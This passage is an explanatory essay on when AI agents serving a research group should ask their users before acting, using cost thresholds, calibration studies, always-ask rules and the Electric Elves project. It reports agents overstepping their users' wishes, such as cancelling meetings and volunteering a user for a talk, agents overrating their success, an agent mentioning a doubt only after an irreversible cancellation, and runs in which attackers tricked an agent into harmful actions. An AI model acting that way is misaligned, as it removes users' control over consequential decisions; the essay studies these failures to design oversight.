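If the two analyses disagree, the record will show that the authors chose the main one before seeing either result. If Mei still thinks the plan is wrong, she can refuse to approve it. She and Tomas should then talk directly, because more messages between their agents are unlikely to help.

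## Calculating when an agent should ask its user

The agents took the 12 disputed patients to Tomas because no further count could settle the matter. More often, an agent has a good idea of the right answer but may be wrong. Suppose Mei wants a shorter methods section, and her agent is 80% sure that she would cut the paragraph on sensor batteries. A short calculation can show whether it should ask her first.

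### The threshold for one user

Let p be the probability that the agent is right, a the asking cost and e the error cost. A right action costs nothing and a wrong one costs e, so acting costs (1 − p)e on average. If the user is always right, asking costs a. The agent should therefore ask when a < (1 − p)e, which is the same as

p < 1 − a/e

If a question takes Mei 10 minutes, including the time she needs to get back to her own work, and repairing the section would take her 40, the threshold is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. At 80% confidence, acting would lose her 8 minutes on average, so the agent should cut the paragraph without asking. If the mistake would lose her a working day of 480 minutes, the threshold rises to 0.979. Acting at 80% confidence would then lose her 96 minutes on average, so the agent should ask.

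*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold minimises the expected cost. In its model the right answer is whatever the person prefers, so the person can't be wrong. That assumption fits when the agent asks Mei which paragraphs she wants to keep, but she could be mistaken about a fact, such as which version of the code produced a table.

If the person is right with probability q, asking costs a + (1 − q)e, because a wrong answer still leads to the error. The agent should then ask when

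p < q − a/e

With q = 0.95, the two thresholds fall to 0.70 and 0.929. The value of q has to fit the questions the agent would ask, which tend to be hard. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) reports a test on 257 programming tasks in which a larger model solved 80.9% of all the tasks but only 55.7% of those that a smaller model had failed. Similarly, Tomas may be right about his code 95% of the time but much less often in the cases that puzzle his agent.

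### Estimating the costs

The formulas require both costs to be in the same unit and treat them as known and fixed. In practice, a group can only guess e. If an error is equally likely to waste 40 or 480 minutes, the average is 260 minutes and the threshold is 0.962. Averaging the thresholds for 40 and 480 minutes would give 0.865, which is too low because an agent that is 90% sure would act and lose 26 minutes on average to avoid a 10-minute question.

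A mistake can also take longer to correct the later somebody notices it. If the time needed to correct the data-cleaning mistake grows from one hour to nine, the threshold rises from 0.833 to 0.981. The agent should use the correction time for the day when somebody is likely to notice the mistake.

A user who finds it hard to estimate e can choose a threshold and check the value of e it implies. A threshold of 0.9 means that an error is ten times as bad as a question. If Mei wouldn't answer ten questions to prevent one such error, 0.9 is too high for her.

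### What overconfidence does

All of this assumes that the agent's confidence is calibrated. If it overrates itself by 10 points and uses a threshold of 0.75, it acts whenever its actual probability of being right is at least 0.65. At 0.65, acting loses 14 minutes on average when e is 40 minutes, which is 4 minutes more than asking takes. In general, the extra time lost on one decision is at most the bias times e, so the same 10-point bias can waste up to 48 minutes when e is 480 minutes.

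The group could raise the threshold to 0.85 if the bias were known and constant, but biases vary with the task. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimate that GPT-5-mini rated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%. But on particular kinds of cases, its estimates ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

Overconfidence can also be much larger than 10 points. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Gemini-based agents, looking back at finished work, predicted a 77% success rate when the true rate was 22%. With a threshold of 0.75, such an agent would typically act without asking, and at e = 40 it would lose 31 minutes on average to save 10.

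Stated confidence can still be useful. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. All the models overestimated their success, but most models' predictions distinguished the tasks they would solve from the others better than chance. A group can therefore record how often its agent was right when it stated a confidence of 0.9, and use that rate as p. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used training to reduce an agent's average calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 on simulated household tasks. Users of Muse or Dots can't retrain the model, so they have to rely on records of its past accuracy.

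Comparing the two expected costs is the easy part. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to do it, and the model made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it generated its own, usually between 75% and 85%, and only about 84% of its decisions were right. Ordinary software can do the comparison, so the group can concentrate on estimating p. By default, models act as if they had very different thresholds, so the group also has to test what its agents actually do.

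### Doing nothing as a third option

The formulas apply when somebody has to make the decision, but an agent that watches a mailbox for ways to help can also do nothing. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, an assistant for the email program Outlook. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then acted, asked or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

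With invented values between 0 and 1, the choice might look like this:

| | The user wants an appointment | The user doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Create the appointment | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, creating it is worth p on average, asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1p, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p. Doing nothing is best when p is below 0.29, asking is best between 0.29 and 0.89, and creating the appointment is best above 0.89. The upper threshold is another form of the earlier one, and equals 1 − a/e if asking always reduces the value by a and an unwanted action reduces it by e.

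Horvitz points out that these thresholds change with the situation. The threshold for acting should rise when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted interruption then does more harm. It should fall when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the assistant fails to act. Users of LookOut could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly.

LookOut could also do only part of a task. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. Mei's agent could similarly leave the battery paragraph in place and mark it as a possible cut. She would then decide when she next read the draft, which would take much less of her attention than a separate question.

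### Long tasks

During a long analysis, an agent can ask at any point, and its chance of success changes as it works. Shaikh models this for a junior agent that can hand its task to a more capable and more expensive senior agent. With n steps left, each of which costs k, the junior agent should hand over when its current estimate of success is below

q − a/e + nk/e

Here q is the probability that the senior agent succeeds, a is the cost of the handover, and e is the cost of a wrong final answer. The last term is the cost of the steps the junior agent no longer has to take. It is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end, where the threshold is the same as for a single decision. With q = 0.95, a = 10, e = 480 and k = 1, the threshold is 0.992 when 30 steps remain, 0.950 when 10 remain, and 0.929 at the end.

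The agent starts from its usual success rate and updates it with signals such as how uncertain the model is about its next word. Suppose it usually succeeds 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A signal that is twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, or a 43% chance of success. A second such signal lowers the estimate to 27%. The agent has to learn how common each signal is from past runs with known results. The method treats signals as independent, which Shaikh acknowledges is false for real models, so the agent counts the same doubt twice if both signals reflect it.

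A more serious weakness is that the formula compares handing over now with finishing alone, and leaves out the option of taking one more step and then deciding with better information. In Shaikh's simulation, an agent that followed the formula handed over 62% of its tasks at the first step, when it had learnt almost nothing, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. A policy that accounted for the value of waiting handed over 40% of the tasks, got 96.0% right and cost less. Its threshold for handing over stayed below 0.1 for nearly the whole task and rose to 0.75 at the last step. Further steps had a very low cost in this simulation, and waiting would be less attractive for an agent with a higher cost per step.

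Shaikh also added failures that looked like successes. When these made up 30% of the failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%. If a group's agent starts asking less often, it hasn't necessarily improved.

The test with real models is encouraging but narrow. The smaller model solved 62.3% of the programming tasks alone. When it handed the larger model every task for which its estimate fell below 0.5, the pair solved 74.7%. The smaller model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through. The pair produced about as much text as the smaller model would have alone, but cost more because the larger model's text is more expensive. The experiment used only one pair of fairly old models, and it didn't test the formula's last term because the threshold was constant.

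Early estimates may be less useful in research. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models on long search tasks and difficult expert questions. For each signal they examined, they measured the probability that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, where 0.5 is chance. Halfway through a task, no signal exceeded 0.60 on average. At the end, the agent's stated confidence reached 0.85 on this measure. Li and colleagues suggest this is because agents keep changing direction. In one set of web searches, agents changed direction in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average, so their early confidence often referred to an approach they later dropped.

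Hathidara's trained agent recognised from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Both results are compatible with an agent asking at the start, if that kind of task usually goes wrong, and at the end of each piece of work, before anything else depends on it.

### When the senior is a person

Shaikh's senior agent responds immediately and takes over the task. A person usually answers one question and hands the task back, so the agent must still take the remaining steps. In that case, the term nk/e disappears and the threshold returns to q − a/e throughout the task.

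A person may also reply late or not at all. Suppose Mei replies in time with probability r, and otherwise her agent acts on its own judgement. Asking then helps only if she replies in time, so the threshold becomes q − a/(re). With q = 0.95, a = 10 and e = 40, the threshold falls from 0.70 if she always replies in time to 0.45 if she does so half the time. The agent should ask less often because it is likely to interrupt her and still have to guess.

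*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how agents in the Electric Elves project made bad decisions when they acted alone after a fixed time limit. At first, the agents waited indefinitely for their users to reply, while colleagues sat in meeting rooms. The researchers then let an agent act if its user hadn't replied within five minutes. As a result, one agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. The researchers replaced the time limit with planned sequences of steps, in which an agent could ask its user, postpone the meeting to gain time, and make the decision itself only if there was still no answer. The length of the postponement also mattered, since an earlier version had delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

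The asking cost also depends on what the agent can do while it waits. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) divide this cost into notifying the person, the time the person spends answering, and the delay. Their agent can continue with other work, keep looking for the answer in existing records, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. They prove that having other work to do can make it better to ask sooner. If Mei's agent still has references to format, it can ask her at once and format them while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, searching the project's files first may be better. They assume the agent knows how likely a search is to succeed, which a personal agent would have to estimate.

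### The case for always-ask rules

A group should require approval for some decisions whatever p is, partly because the formula treats a person's answer only as evidence about what is right. If q is 0.95, an agent that is 96% sure never asks, however serious an error would be. But Tomas's approval of the final paper gives the group his consent, rather than a prediction about whether the paper is ready.

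Irreversible harm is another reason. If the group would lose 10,000 minutes, or about four working weeks, to an error and 10 minutes to a question, the threshold is 0.999. To be 95% confident that an agent is wrong less than once in 1,000 decisions, the group would need about 3,000 comparable decisions without an error, compared with about 140 for a threshold of 0.979. A group of three writing one paper won't have either record.

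*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that improving the model, its plans or its instructions can't reduce the harm from an irreversible action. People have to change the tools or postpone the action. For example, an email system that holds each message for ten minutes gives Mei time to stop one.

Sometimes nobody can estimate e. Mei can't say how much it would harm her if a competing laboratory saw the draft figure. In other cases, such as the outlier rule, p means little because there is no correct answer to check it against. An agent may also mention a doubt too late. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that matched more than one item. In one version of the test, Qwen3.5-27B told the user about the other match in 63% of the cases where it went ahead with an irreversible cancellation, but only afterwards. Software outside the agent should therefore enforce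 an always-ask rule where possible.

### The cost of fixed rules

The objection to such rules is that they waste people's time. If an agent is 99% sure and an error would waste 40 minutes, acting without asking wastes 24 seconds on average, while asking takes 10 minutes. People who receive many pointless requests may also start approving them without reading them.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives an idea of how often a fixed rule interrupts the user. It sorts an agent's actions into five classes by how far someone can undo them. An action is fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The least reversible class includes sending content to outsiders and any action the software doesn't recognise. By default, the software asks the user about actions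 in the three least reversible classes.

The researchers applied several rules to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Some runs were ordinary tasks. In others, someone had tried to trick the agent, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of these.

| Rule | Requests per ordinary run | Harmful actions that would have needed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about severe actions only | 0.90 | 9 of 29 |
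| Ask before any change | 1.57 | 18 of 29 |
| Ask by reversibility, and before possible leaks of data the agent has read | 1.57 | 29 of 29 |

The last rule found 11 more harmful actions than the second with almost no extra requests, but only because it treated visits to web pages as possible leaks. Asking only about severe actions would have avoided over 40% of the requests but missed most of the attacks. Saving copies of files so that the agent could undo its changes avoided only one request in the 1,209 ordinary runs. The test doesn't show how people would have answered the requests, and a research group's tasks would produce different numbers.

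People can also disagree about what is reversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 classifications, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, he agreed with the original label in 75 cases and chose a less reversible class in 67. A group would do better to write a few narrow rules for actions it can name, such as sending a figure, than to require approval for everything that looks risky.

### Combining rules and thresholds

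The Electric Elves agents eventually calculated most decisions but let users add constraints that forbade or required particular actions. A research group can do the same by checking its fixed rules first and using a threshold for decisions the rules leave open. The thresholds below assume that each question takes 10 minutes of the user's time. They don't count anyone else's time, so they are too low when an error would also waste colleagues' time.

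| Decision | Fixed rule | Reason | What the agent may decide by threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a meeting | None, if all three have marked the new time as free | The group can move it back | Whether the calendars are up to date. With e = 40, it acts from 0.75. |
| Choosing an outlier rule | Tomas decides | Nobody can check the agent's confidence | Whether to correct an obvious typing error in his code. With e = 480 and q = 0.95, it acts from 0.929. |
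| Sending a draft figure | Mei approves the version and the recipient | Nobody can undo a disclosure | Which colours to use in the version she will see. With e = 40, it acts from 0.75. |
| Requesting patient-level data | Mei's and Tomas's agents don't request it, and Ruth's agent refuses | Neither Mei nor Tomas can authorise a release | Nothing |
| Submitting the paper | All three approve the version, and Mei submits it | The journal needs their consent | How to format the reference list beforehand. With e = 40, it acts from 0.75. |

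The two methods also differ in what the agent does when its user doesn't reply. If Mei doesn't answer a question about colours, her agent can choose some and carry on, because she will see the figure before anyone else does. If she doesn't answer when it asks permission to send the figure, the agent has to keep waiting, even if Tomas needs it that afternoon.

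## Agreeing on thresholds when several people are affected

An agent that counts only its user's time can act when the group would want it to ask. Suppose Ruth has booked the hospital's server for two o'clock to produce the summary tables, and Mei's agent is filling in the settings, including the patients' age groups. Asking about the age groups would take 10 minutes. If the groups are too small, the hospital will refuse to release the tables. Mei would then lose 30 minutes correcting her text, and Ruth would lose 1,200 minutes (20 hours) preparing another run and applying for a new check.

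If the agent counts only Mei's time, the threshold is 1 − 10/30 = 0.667. If it also counts Ruth's, the threshold is 1 − 10/1,230 = 0.992. An agent that is 95% sure of the age groups would act under the first threshold but ask under the second. Acting would take, on average, 1.5 minutes of Mei's time and an hour of Ruth's.

In general, the group adds up the asking costs (A) and the error costs (E) of everyone the decision affects, and the agent asks when

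p < 1 − A/E

The time lost by asking, A, includes delays to other people. If the question also delayed Tomas by 20 minutes, A would be 30 and the threshold would fall to 0.976.

Personal agents may not consider the burden on other people unless the group tells them to. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests whether an agent stays loyal to the person it represents when someone with different interests presses it for information or concessions. This test suits an agent that negotiates with a vendor, but an agent that treated Ruth like a vendor would leave her 20 hours out of its decision.

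### Four ways to agree

The group can let the affected person decide, apply the strictest threshold anyone wants, add up the disadvantages to everyone, or leave the choice to a named coordinator.

| Rule | Is it fair? | What if someone overstates a cost? | Does work drift to the most permissive agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affected person decides | It protects Ruth, but others may have to answer the questions she wants asked | Nobody checks her figure | Not if her threshold binds every agent |
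| The strictest threshold applies | Nobody bears a risk they rejected, but everyone pays for the most cautious member | One exaggeration binds the whole group | Not if it binds every agent |
| Costs are added | An hour counts the same whoever loses it, but one person may still bear most of the losses | The threshold rises, though others can question the figure | Yes, if each agent does its own sum |
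| A coordinator decides | This depends on the coordinator, who has interests too | The coordinator can reject the figure | The coordinator can notice and reassign the work |

Letting the affected person set the threshold works best if that person also answers the questions. If Ruth sets the threshold and Mei answers, the questions take none of Ruth's time, so she might as well have the agent ask every time. If Ruth answers them herself, each question takes her 10 minutes, and she would choose a threshold of 1 − 10/1,200, which also rounds to 0.992.

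Using the strictest person's threshold can be too lax when an error hurts several people a little. If Mei, Tomas and Ruth would each lose 60 minutes to an error, and asking takes 10 minutes, all three would choose a threshold of 0.833, so the strictest is also 0.833. An agent that is 90% sure would then act without asking, and the group would lose 18 minutes on average to avoid a 10-minute question. Adding the three people's losses raises the threshold to 0.944, so the agent would ask.

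A stricter version has all three agents check each decision and lets any of them stop it. Suppose each agent independently asks a needless question on 20% of the decisions that are safe to take. At least one agent would then ask on 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of them. Over 100 safe decisions, people would answer about 49 questions instead of 20, which takes nearly five extra hours. But the group would also catch more errors. If each agent independently missed 20% of the cases that needed a question, all three would miss only 0.8%. Both effects will be weaker if the agents use the same model, because they will often make the same mistakes in the same cases.

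Two recent frameworks for a single agent that serves several people, *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) and *Harness-MU* (2026), also add up the effects on everyone. Both can give some people more weight than others, and *Harness-MU* bases the weights on rank in the organisation. If Mei's group gave Ruth's time a tenth of the weight of Mei's, the threshold for the age groups would fall to 0.933 and the agent would act, even though Ruth would still lose an hour on average. Rank is a poor reason to give someone's hours more weight, though it may be a good reason to let them make a decision.

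Both frameworks also limit what the agent may do to raise the total. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, for example, an agent may not reveal private information to someone without access to it, however much the others would gain. Mei's group adds up costs only for decisions that its always-ask rules leave open.

Adding up the time each person would lose to an error gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Ruth claimed 12,000 minutes, the threshold would rise to 0.9992. An agent that is 99.5% sure would then ask a 10-minute question to avoid an average loss of about 6 minutes. The group can limit this by asking each person to break down their estimate, such as 6 hours to prepare the run and 14 for the new check, and by comparing the total with the time the first real error takes.

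A coordinator can settle disputes over such figures and notice patterns that aren't visible in any single decision. Scerri and colleagues warn that agents can each act responsibly and still pick the same person to give a talk week after week. *Adjusting the Autonomy of Collections of Agents in Multiagent Systems*, by Cheng, Micacchi and Cohen, discusses making a central agent the coordinator. In a group of three, a person can do it. Mei is the obvious choice, but she wants the paper finished in four weeks and may underestimate how much of Ruth's time it takes.

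Whichever rule the group chooses, it should set the threshold by decision, not by agent. Suppose Mei's agent fills in settings once it is 67% sure, while Tomas's waits until it is 99% sure. Mei's agent will finish sooner, so people will send it more of this work, and the group will end up with a threshold it didn't choose. A common threshold doesn't fully prevent this, because an overconfident agent will still act sooner. The group should therefore log which agent made each decision.

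For most shared work, I expect adding up the harm to everyone affected to be the best starting point, because it is the only one of the four rules that accounts for harm spread over several people. If nobody can express the harm in minutes, the affected person should decide.

### Whom to ask

When a decision needs a particular person's authority, the agent has to ask that person. Otherwise, it should ask whoever is most likely to be right. Mei is easy to reach but may not know which age groups the hospital accepts. If she would be right only 60% of the time, the threshold for asking her is 0.6 − 10/1,230 = 0.592, so an agent that is 95% sure shouldn't ask her. If Ruth would be right 99% of the time, the threshold is 0.982, and the same agent should ask her.

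The reason for asking also helps to identify the right person. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that declines to decide gives a reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or the limits of its authority. Software then sends the question to a suitable person or group. An agent that lacks evidence needs someone who knows the answer, and one that lacks authority needs someone who is allowed to give permission. Asking a whole group is risky because each member may expect another to reply, so Mei's agent should address the question to Ruth and only copy the others.

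If Ruth is away, the agent needs a substitute who has agreed to take over. In the same protocol's end-of-shift procedure, one person gives another a summary of each task, its status, the next step, anything blocking it and the rules that apply. The tasks transfer only when the other person accepts them. Ruth could use this procedure to hand her work to the hospital's data manager before her leave.

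### When nobody answers

An agent that gets no reply can keep waiting. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent that hands over a decision stops work until a person, a workflow or an agent with more authority responds. Waiting is right for a release of patient data, where silence must never count as permission. But if the question is whether Mei will be late for a meeting, Tomas and Ruth lose time while the agent waits.

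The agent can also act without an answer once a time limit passes. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* gives the example of a customer who has two orders and asks to cancel one without saying which. The agent offers a person a set of answers and uses a default if nobody chooses in time. If the default is badly chosen, the agent may cancel the wrong order, so a default works better if it is easy to undo, such as leaving both orders in place and writing to the customer.

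Between these two, an agent can delay by postponing the task, trying someone else, or continuing to look for the answer. Wang and colleagues show that once an agent has no other work left, whether it does better to search again or ask depends on how many searches have already failed.

### The transfer-of-control model

Scerri and colleagues developed a model for comparing sequences of such steps. It has four parts:

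- the value of each party's decision, V(t), which depends on how likely the person or agent is to be right at time t and how much an error would cost
- the chance of a reply, P(t), which describes how likely the person is to reply at each moment
- the cost of waiting, W(t), which grows until a deadline, after which the delay can do no further harm
- actions that buy time, which have a cost of their own but make further waiting cheaper

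Postponing a meeting by 15 minutes, for example, inconveniences the other attendees, but waiting for the user then does as little harm as it did 15 minutes earlier.

If an agent asks its user and decides by itself at time T when no reply has come, the expected value of this plan is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) [V_user(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) [V_agent(T) − W(T)]

where S(T) is the probability that the user hasn't replied by time T. The integral covers every moment at which the user might reply, and the last term covers the case in which the agent has to decide.

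The agent should stop waiting and decide for itself once the expected harm from further delay exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own. If each extra minute of delay does the same harm and the user is equally likely to reply in each one, the balance between waiting and deciding never changes, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. A time limit makes sense when delay becomes more harmful or a reply becomes less likely as time passes.

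Delaying to allow more time for a reply helps most when a reply is moderately likely, because a user who is about to answer doesn't need the extra time and one who is on a flight won't use it. No particular number of delays is always best. In tests on randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best plan involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When waiting did almost no harm, the best plan was usually to give the decision to the best decision-maker and wait.

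### A sequence for the age groups

At noon, Mei's agent asks Ruth which age groups to use. Ruth is in her clinic, and there is a 60% chance she will reply before the run booked for two. If the agent waits and the booking lapses, the next one is a week later, and the group would lose 300 minutes. The agent can instead move the booking to nine the next morning, and the group would lose 15 minutes. If Ruth hasn't replied by two, there is a 90% chance she will by nine.

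| Plan | Average loss in minutes |
|---|---|
| Fill in the settings at once | 0.05 × 1,230 = 61.5 |
| Ask, and let the booking lapse if there is no reply | 10 + 0.4 × 300 = 130 |
| Ask, then decide at two if there is no reply | 10 + 0.4 × 61.5 = 34.6 |
| Ask, move the booking at two, then decide at nine | 10 + 0.4 × (15 + 0.1 × 61.5) = 18.5 |

The figures assume that Ruth's answer is right and that the question takes 10 minutes whether or not she replies. The last plan is the best, and moving the booking would be worthwhile if it took less than about 55 minutes. If it takes 15 minutes, it is worthwhile when the chance that Ruth will reply overnight is above about 24%. On the first day of her leave, that chance is close to zero, so the agent should ask the data manager instead.

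### Electric Elves

The model came from Electric Elves, a system that researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute built for their own group. It ran day and night from 1 June 2000, with interruptions for repairs and improvements. In *Electric Elves*, Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues describe about 15 agents, nine of which each represented one person. A personal agent, called Friday, tracked its user's location through calendars, computer activity and a satellite receiver attached to a handheld computer. It could reschedule meetings, order lunch and offer its user as a speaker.

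In the first version, each agent used its user's past answers to learn what to do and when to ask. Early tests went well, but Scerri and colleagues recorded four serious failures once the agents were in daily use with the five-minute time limit.

| What an agent did | Why | How the redesign prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled a meeting with the division director | It had learnt too broad a rule from its examples | It treats a wrong cancellation as very costly and asks first |
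| Cancelled the weekly research meeting | The time limit forced it to choose | It can postpone the meeting to give its user longer |
| Postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It followed a correct rule that ignored the nuisance to others | It prefers one longer delay and can't postpone a meeting a fourth time |
| Offered its user as a speaker against his wishes | It had learnt too broad a rule, and the time limit made it act on it | It can wait longer for an answer |

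The redesigned agents used a Markov decision process, a model of the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the likely results and their value. From this model, they calculated the best action for every situation in advance. The agents distinguished 2,800 situations for each meeting, mainly because they divided time very finely. In one resulting plan, the agent would ask the user five minutes before the meeting, keep waiting at the starting time, and postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user was still missing five minutes later.

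The best plan depended on where the user was. People took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether they would give a talk. The researchers used these times to estimate the value of several plans, in arbitrary units:

| Situation | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
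|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The losses are enormous because the penalty for waiting is assumed to grow exponentially, so only the ranking of the plans is very informative. Asking the user was very useful when the user was in the office, but no better than deciding at once when many people were waiting for someone far away.

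Experiments with the redesigned software also showed that higher stakes don't always call for more questions. The agents asked most often when changing a meeting would be moderately disruptive. They could safely change the meeting if the disruption would be small and leave it alone if the disruption would be very large.

### Constraints and results

The users' constraints applied to situations as well as actions. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Another constraint required an agent to hand over the decision five minutes before a meeting if colleagues had already heard whether its user would attend. The software also ruled out earlier steps that could lead to a forbidden situation. It ranked prohibitions first, requirements second and expected value last. The researchers proved that the agents would obey the prohibitions whenever the constraints allowed it, though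 the proof can't cover events missing from the model, such as a wrong calendar entry.

The researchers combined ten constraints from all the users, which removed 1,180 of 2,760 possible situations. The agents still had choices to make in the other 1,580, and each user had supplied fewer than ten constraints. A few written prohibitions can therefore greatly narrow an agent's behaviour, but they can't replace its judgement.

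Chalupsky and colleagues report that the agents monitored 1,128 meetings. Of these, 285 were rescheduled, 230 by an agent's decision and 55 by a person's. Scerri and colleagues report nearly 700 meetings between June and December 2000, and the totals may differ because the two papers counted shared meetings differently. The agents also chose speakers by auction, in which each agent stated whether its user was able and willing to give the talk. They settled six of the eight auctions on their own, and people stepped in for the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a visitor.

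After the redesign, the agents didn't repeat any of the four serious failures, and their remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. Group members sent far fewer emails about delays. These results are encouraging, but the users belonged to the group that built the system, and there was no comparison group. *Beyond the Elves* (Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues, 2008) reports that a later version for monitoring travel didn't go exactly as planned at DARPA, the US defence research agency.

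The agents also had effects that a count of meetings doesn't measure. Users felt they had less privacy because a web page showed where they were. Some came to meetings a minute or two early so that their agents wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting. A later article, also titled *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), includes privacy and social norms among the project's main lessons.

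The model has limits that matter for Mei's group. It assumes that users answer correctly, and it treats each decision separately, although someone with ten open questions will answer each more slowly. It also doesn't account for what other agents are about to do. If Tomas's agent is going to postpone the call anyway, Mei's agent doesn't need to ask her whether she will be late.

Mei's group of three can write its sequence in plain language and doesn't need to program a Markov decision process. For the auctions, where costs and reply times hardly varied, the researchers replaced theirs with three lines of code that waited for the team leader and then decided. When tested on the records of three auctions, the two versions closed the bidding within a few hours of each other.

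### An agreement for Mei, Tomas and Ruth

The agreement adds to the three mandates and doesn't replace any of their always-ask rules.

1. A threshold belongs to a decision, whichever agent makes it. We add up the costs to all three of us, and each of us explains our own estimate in a sentence.
2. If we can't express the harm in minutes, the person it would affect decides.
3. Agents ask Tomas about the analysis, Ruth about the hospital, and Mei about the text, the figures and the timetable. While Ruth is away, they ask the data manager about the tasks the hospital has assigned to him.
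4. Only the agent that is doing a task asks about it. The other agents send it their doubts.
5. Every question gives a deadline and states what the agent will do if nobody answers.
6. If the deadline passes, the agent may postpone the task once, by up to a day, and ask again. If there is still no answer, it chooses the option that is easiest to undo and tells all of us.
7. Silence never permits an agent to share a figure, release data or submit the paper.
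8. We review these rules in the weekly call and after any error that wastes more than an hour. Any of us may raise a threshold immediately, but must then help to answer the extra questions until the next call. Lowering a threshold needs all three of us. No agent may change the rules, and they expire on day 28.

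## Keeping requests within the time people have

Anyone in Mei's group who raises a threshold must help answer the extra questions. Whether they have time depends on how many questions the agents already ask.

The user time an agent needs each day equals its number of consequential steps, multiplied by the share it escalates and the minutes each escalation takes. An agent that takes 200 such steps a day and escalates 5% of them, at 6 minutes each, uses an hour of its user's day (200 × 0.05 × 6 = 60 minutes). At 600 steps a day and the same escalation rate, it uses three hours, and it would have to cut the rate to about 1.7% to get back to one hour.

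In a group, some people get more questions than others. If three agents each take 200 steps a day and escalate 5% of them, they ask 30 questions. If half of these concern the analysis, Tomas spends 90 minutes a day answering them, even though his own agent may have sent only a few. The group should therefore limit how many questions each person receives as well as how many each agent sends.

The number of actions agents take per prompt can grow quickly. In *Atria Dawn*, Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 22 people who used agents to develop a language model for research and engineering. For each person, they divided the agents' actions by the person's prompts over the previous seven days. The daily median rose from 11.0 on 7 August 2026 to 28.5 on 4 September. An agent that escalated 5% of its actions would have asked roughly one question for every two prompts at the start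 and almost three at the end.

The ratio doesn't show whether the work got better. It also rises when an agent retries a failed command ten times, or when a user puts three instructions into one prompt. Participants reported that 95.9% of the agents' main outputs went into the finished work in some form and that 56.5% needed substantial revision, but these overall figures don't show a trend. The ratio also doesn't show that the agents became more autonomous. Guo and colleagues point out that people still made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and parameters.

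Many of these researchers had switched off permission requests so that long runs wouldn't stall. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that convenience, not a deliberate decision about authority, determined what the agents could do. A group that doesn't plan for the load of permission requests may end up letting convenience decide too.

### Choosing which questions to ask

If asking takes 6 minutes of the user's spare time and an error loses 120 minutes, the escalation threshold is 1 − 6/120 = 0.95. On a full day, the user has to skip other review to answer. If each answer displaces 12 minutes of more valuable review, asking effectively takes 18 minutes and the threshold falls to 1 − 18/120 = 0.85. An agent that is 90% sure would therefore ask on a quiet day but act without asking on a full one.

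With the lower threshold, the group accepts more errors because it has no time to prevent them, even though those errors are just as harmful. If it doesn't want to accept them, it has to give the agents less work. Always-ask rules still apply unchanged on busy days.

When a person doesn't have time to answer every question, the agents should rank the questions by the loss avoided per minute of answering. Suppose Tomas has 24 minutes and five questions to answer, and his answers are always right. The average loss is (1 − p)e, as before.

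| Question | Agent's confidence | Error cost (minutes) | Average loss if the agent acts | Minutes to answer | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code use the latest list of sensor faults? | 0.90 | 480 | 48 | 6 | 8.0 |
| Does the code wrongly count planned visits as returns to hospital? | 0.95 | 1,200 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Should table 2 have one decimal place or two? | 0.60 | 30 | 12 | 3 | 4.0 |
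| What should the label on the time axis be? | 0.50 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Should the appendix include the test runs? | 0.70 | 30 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |

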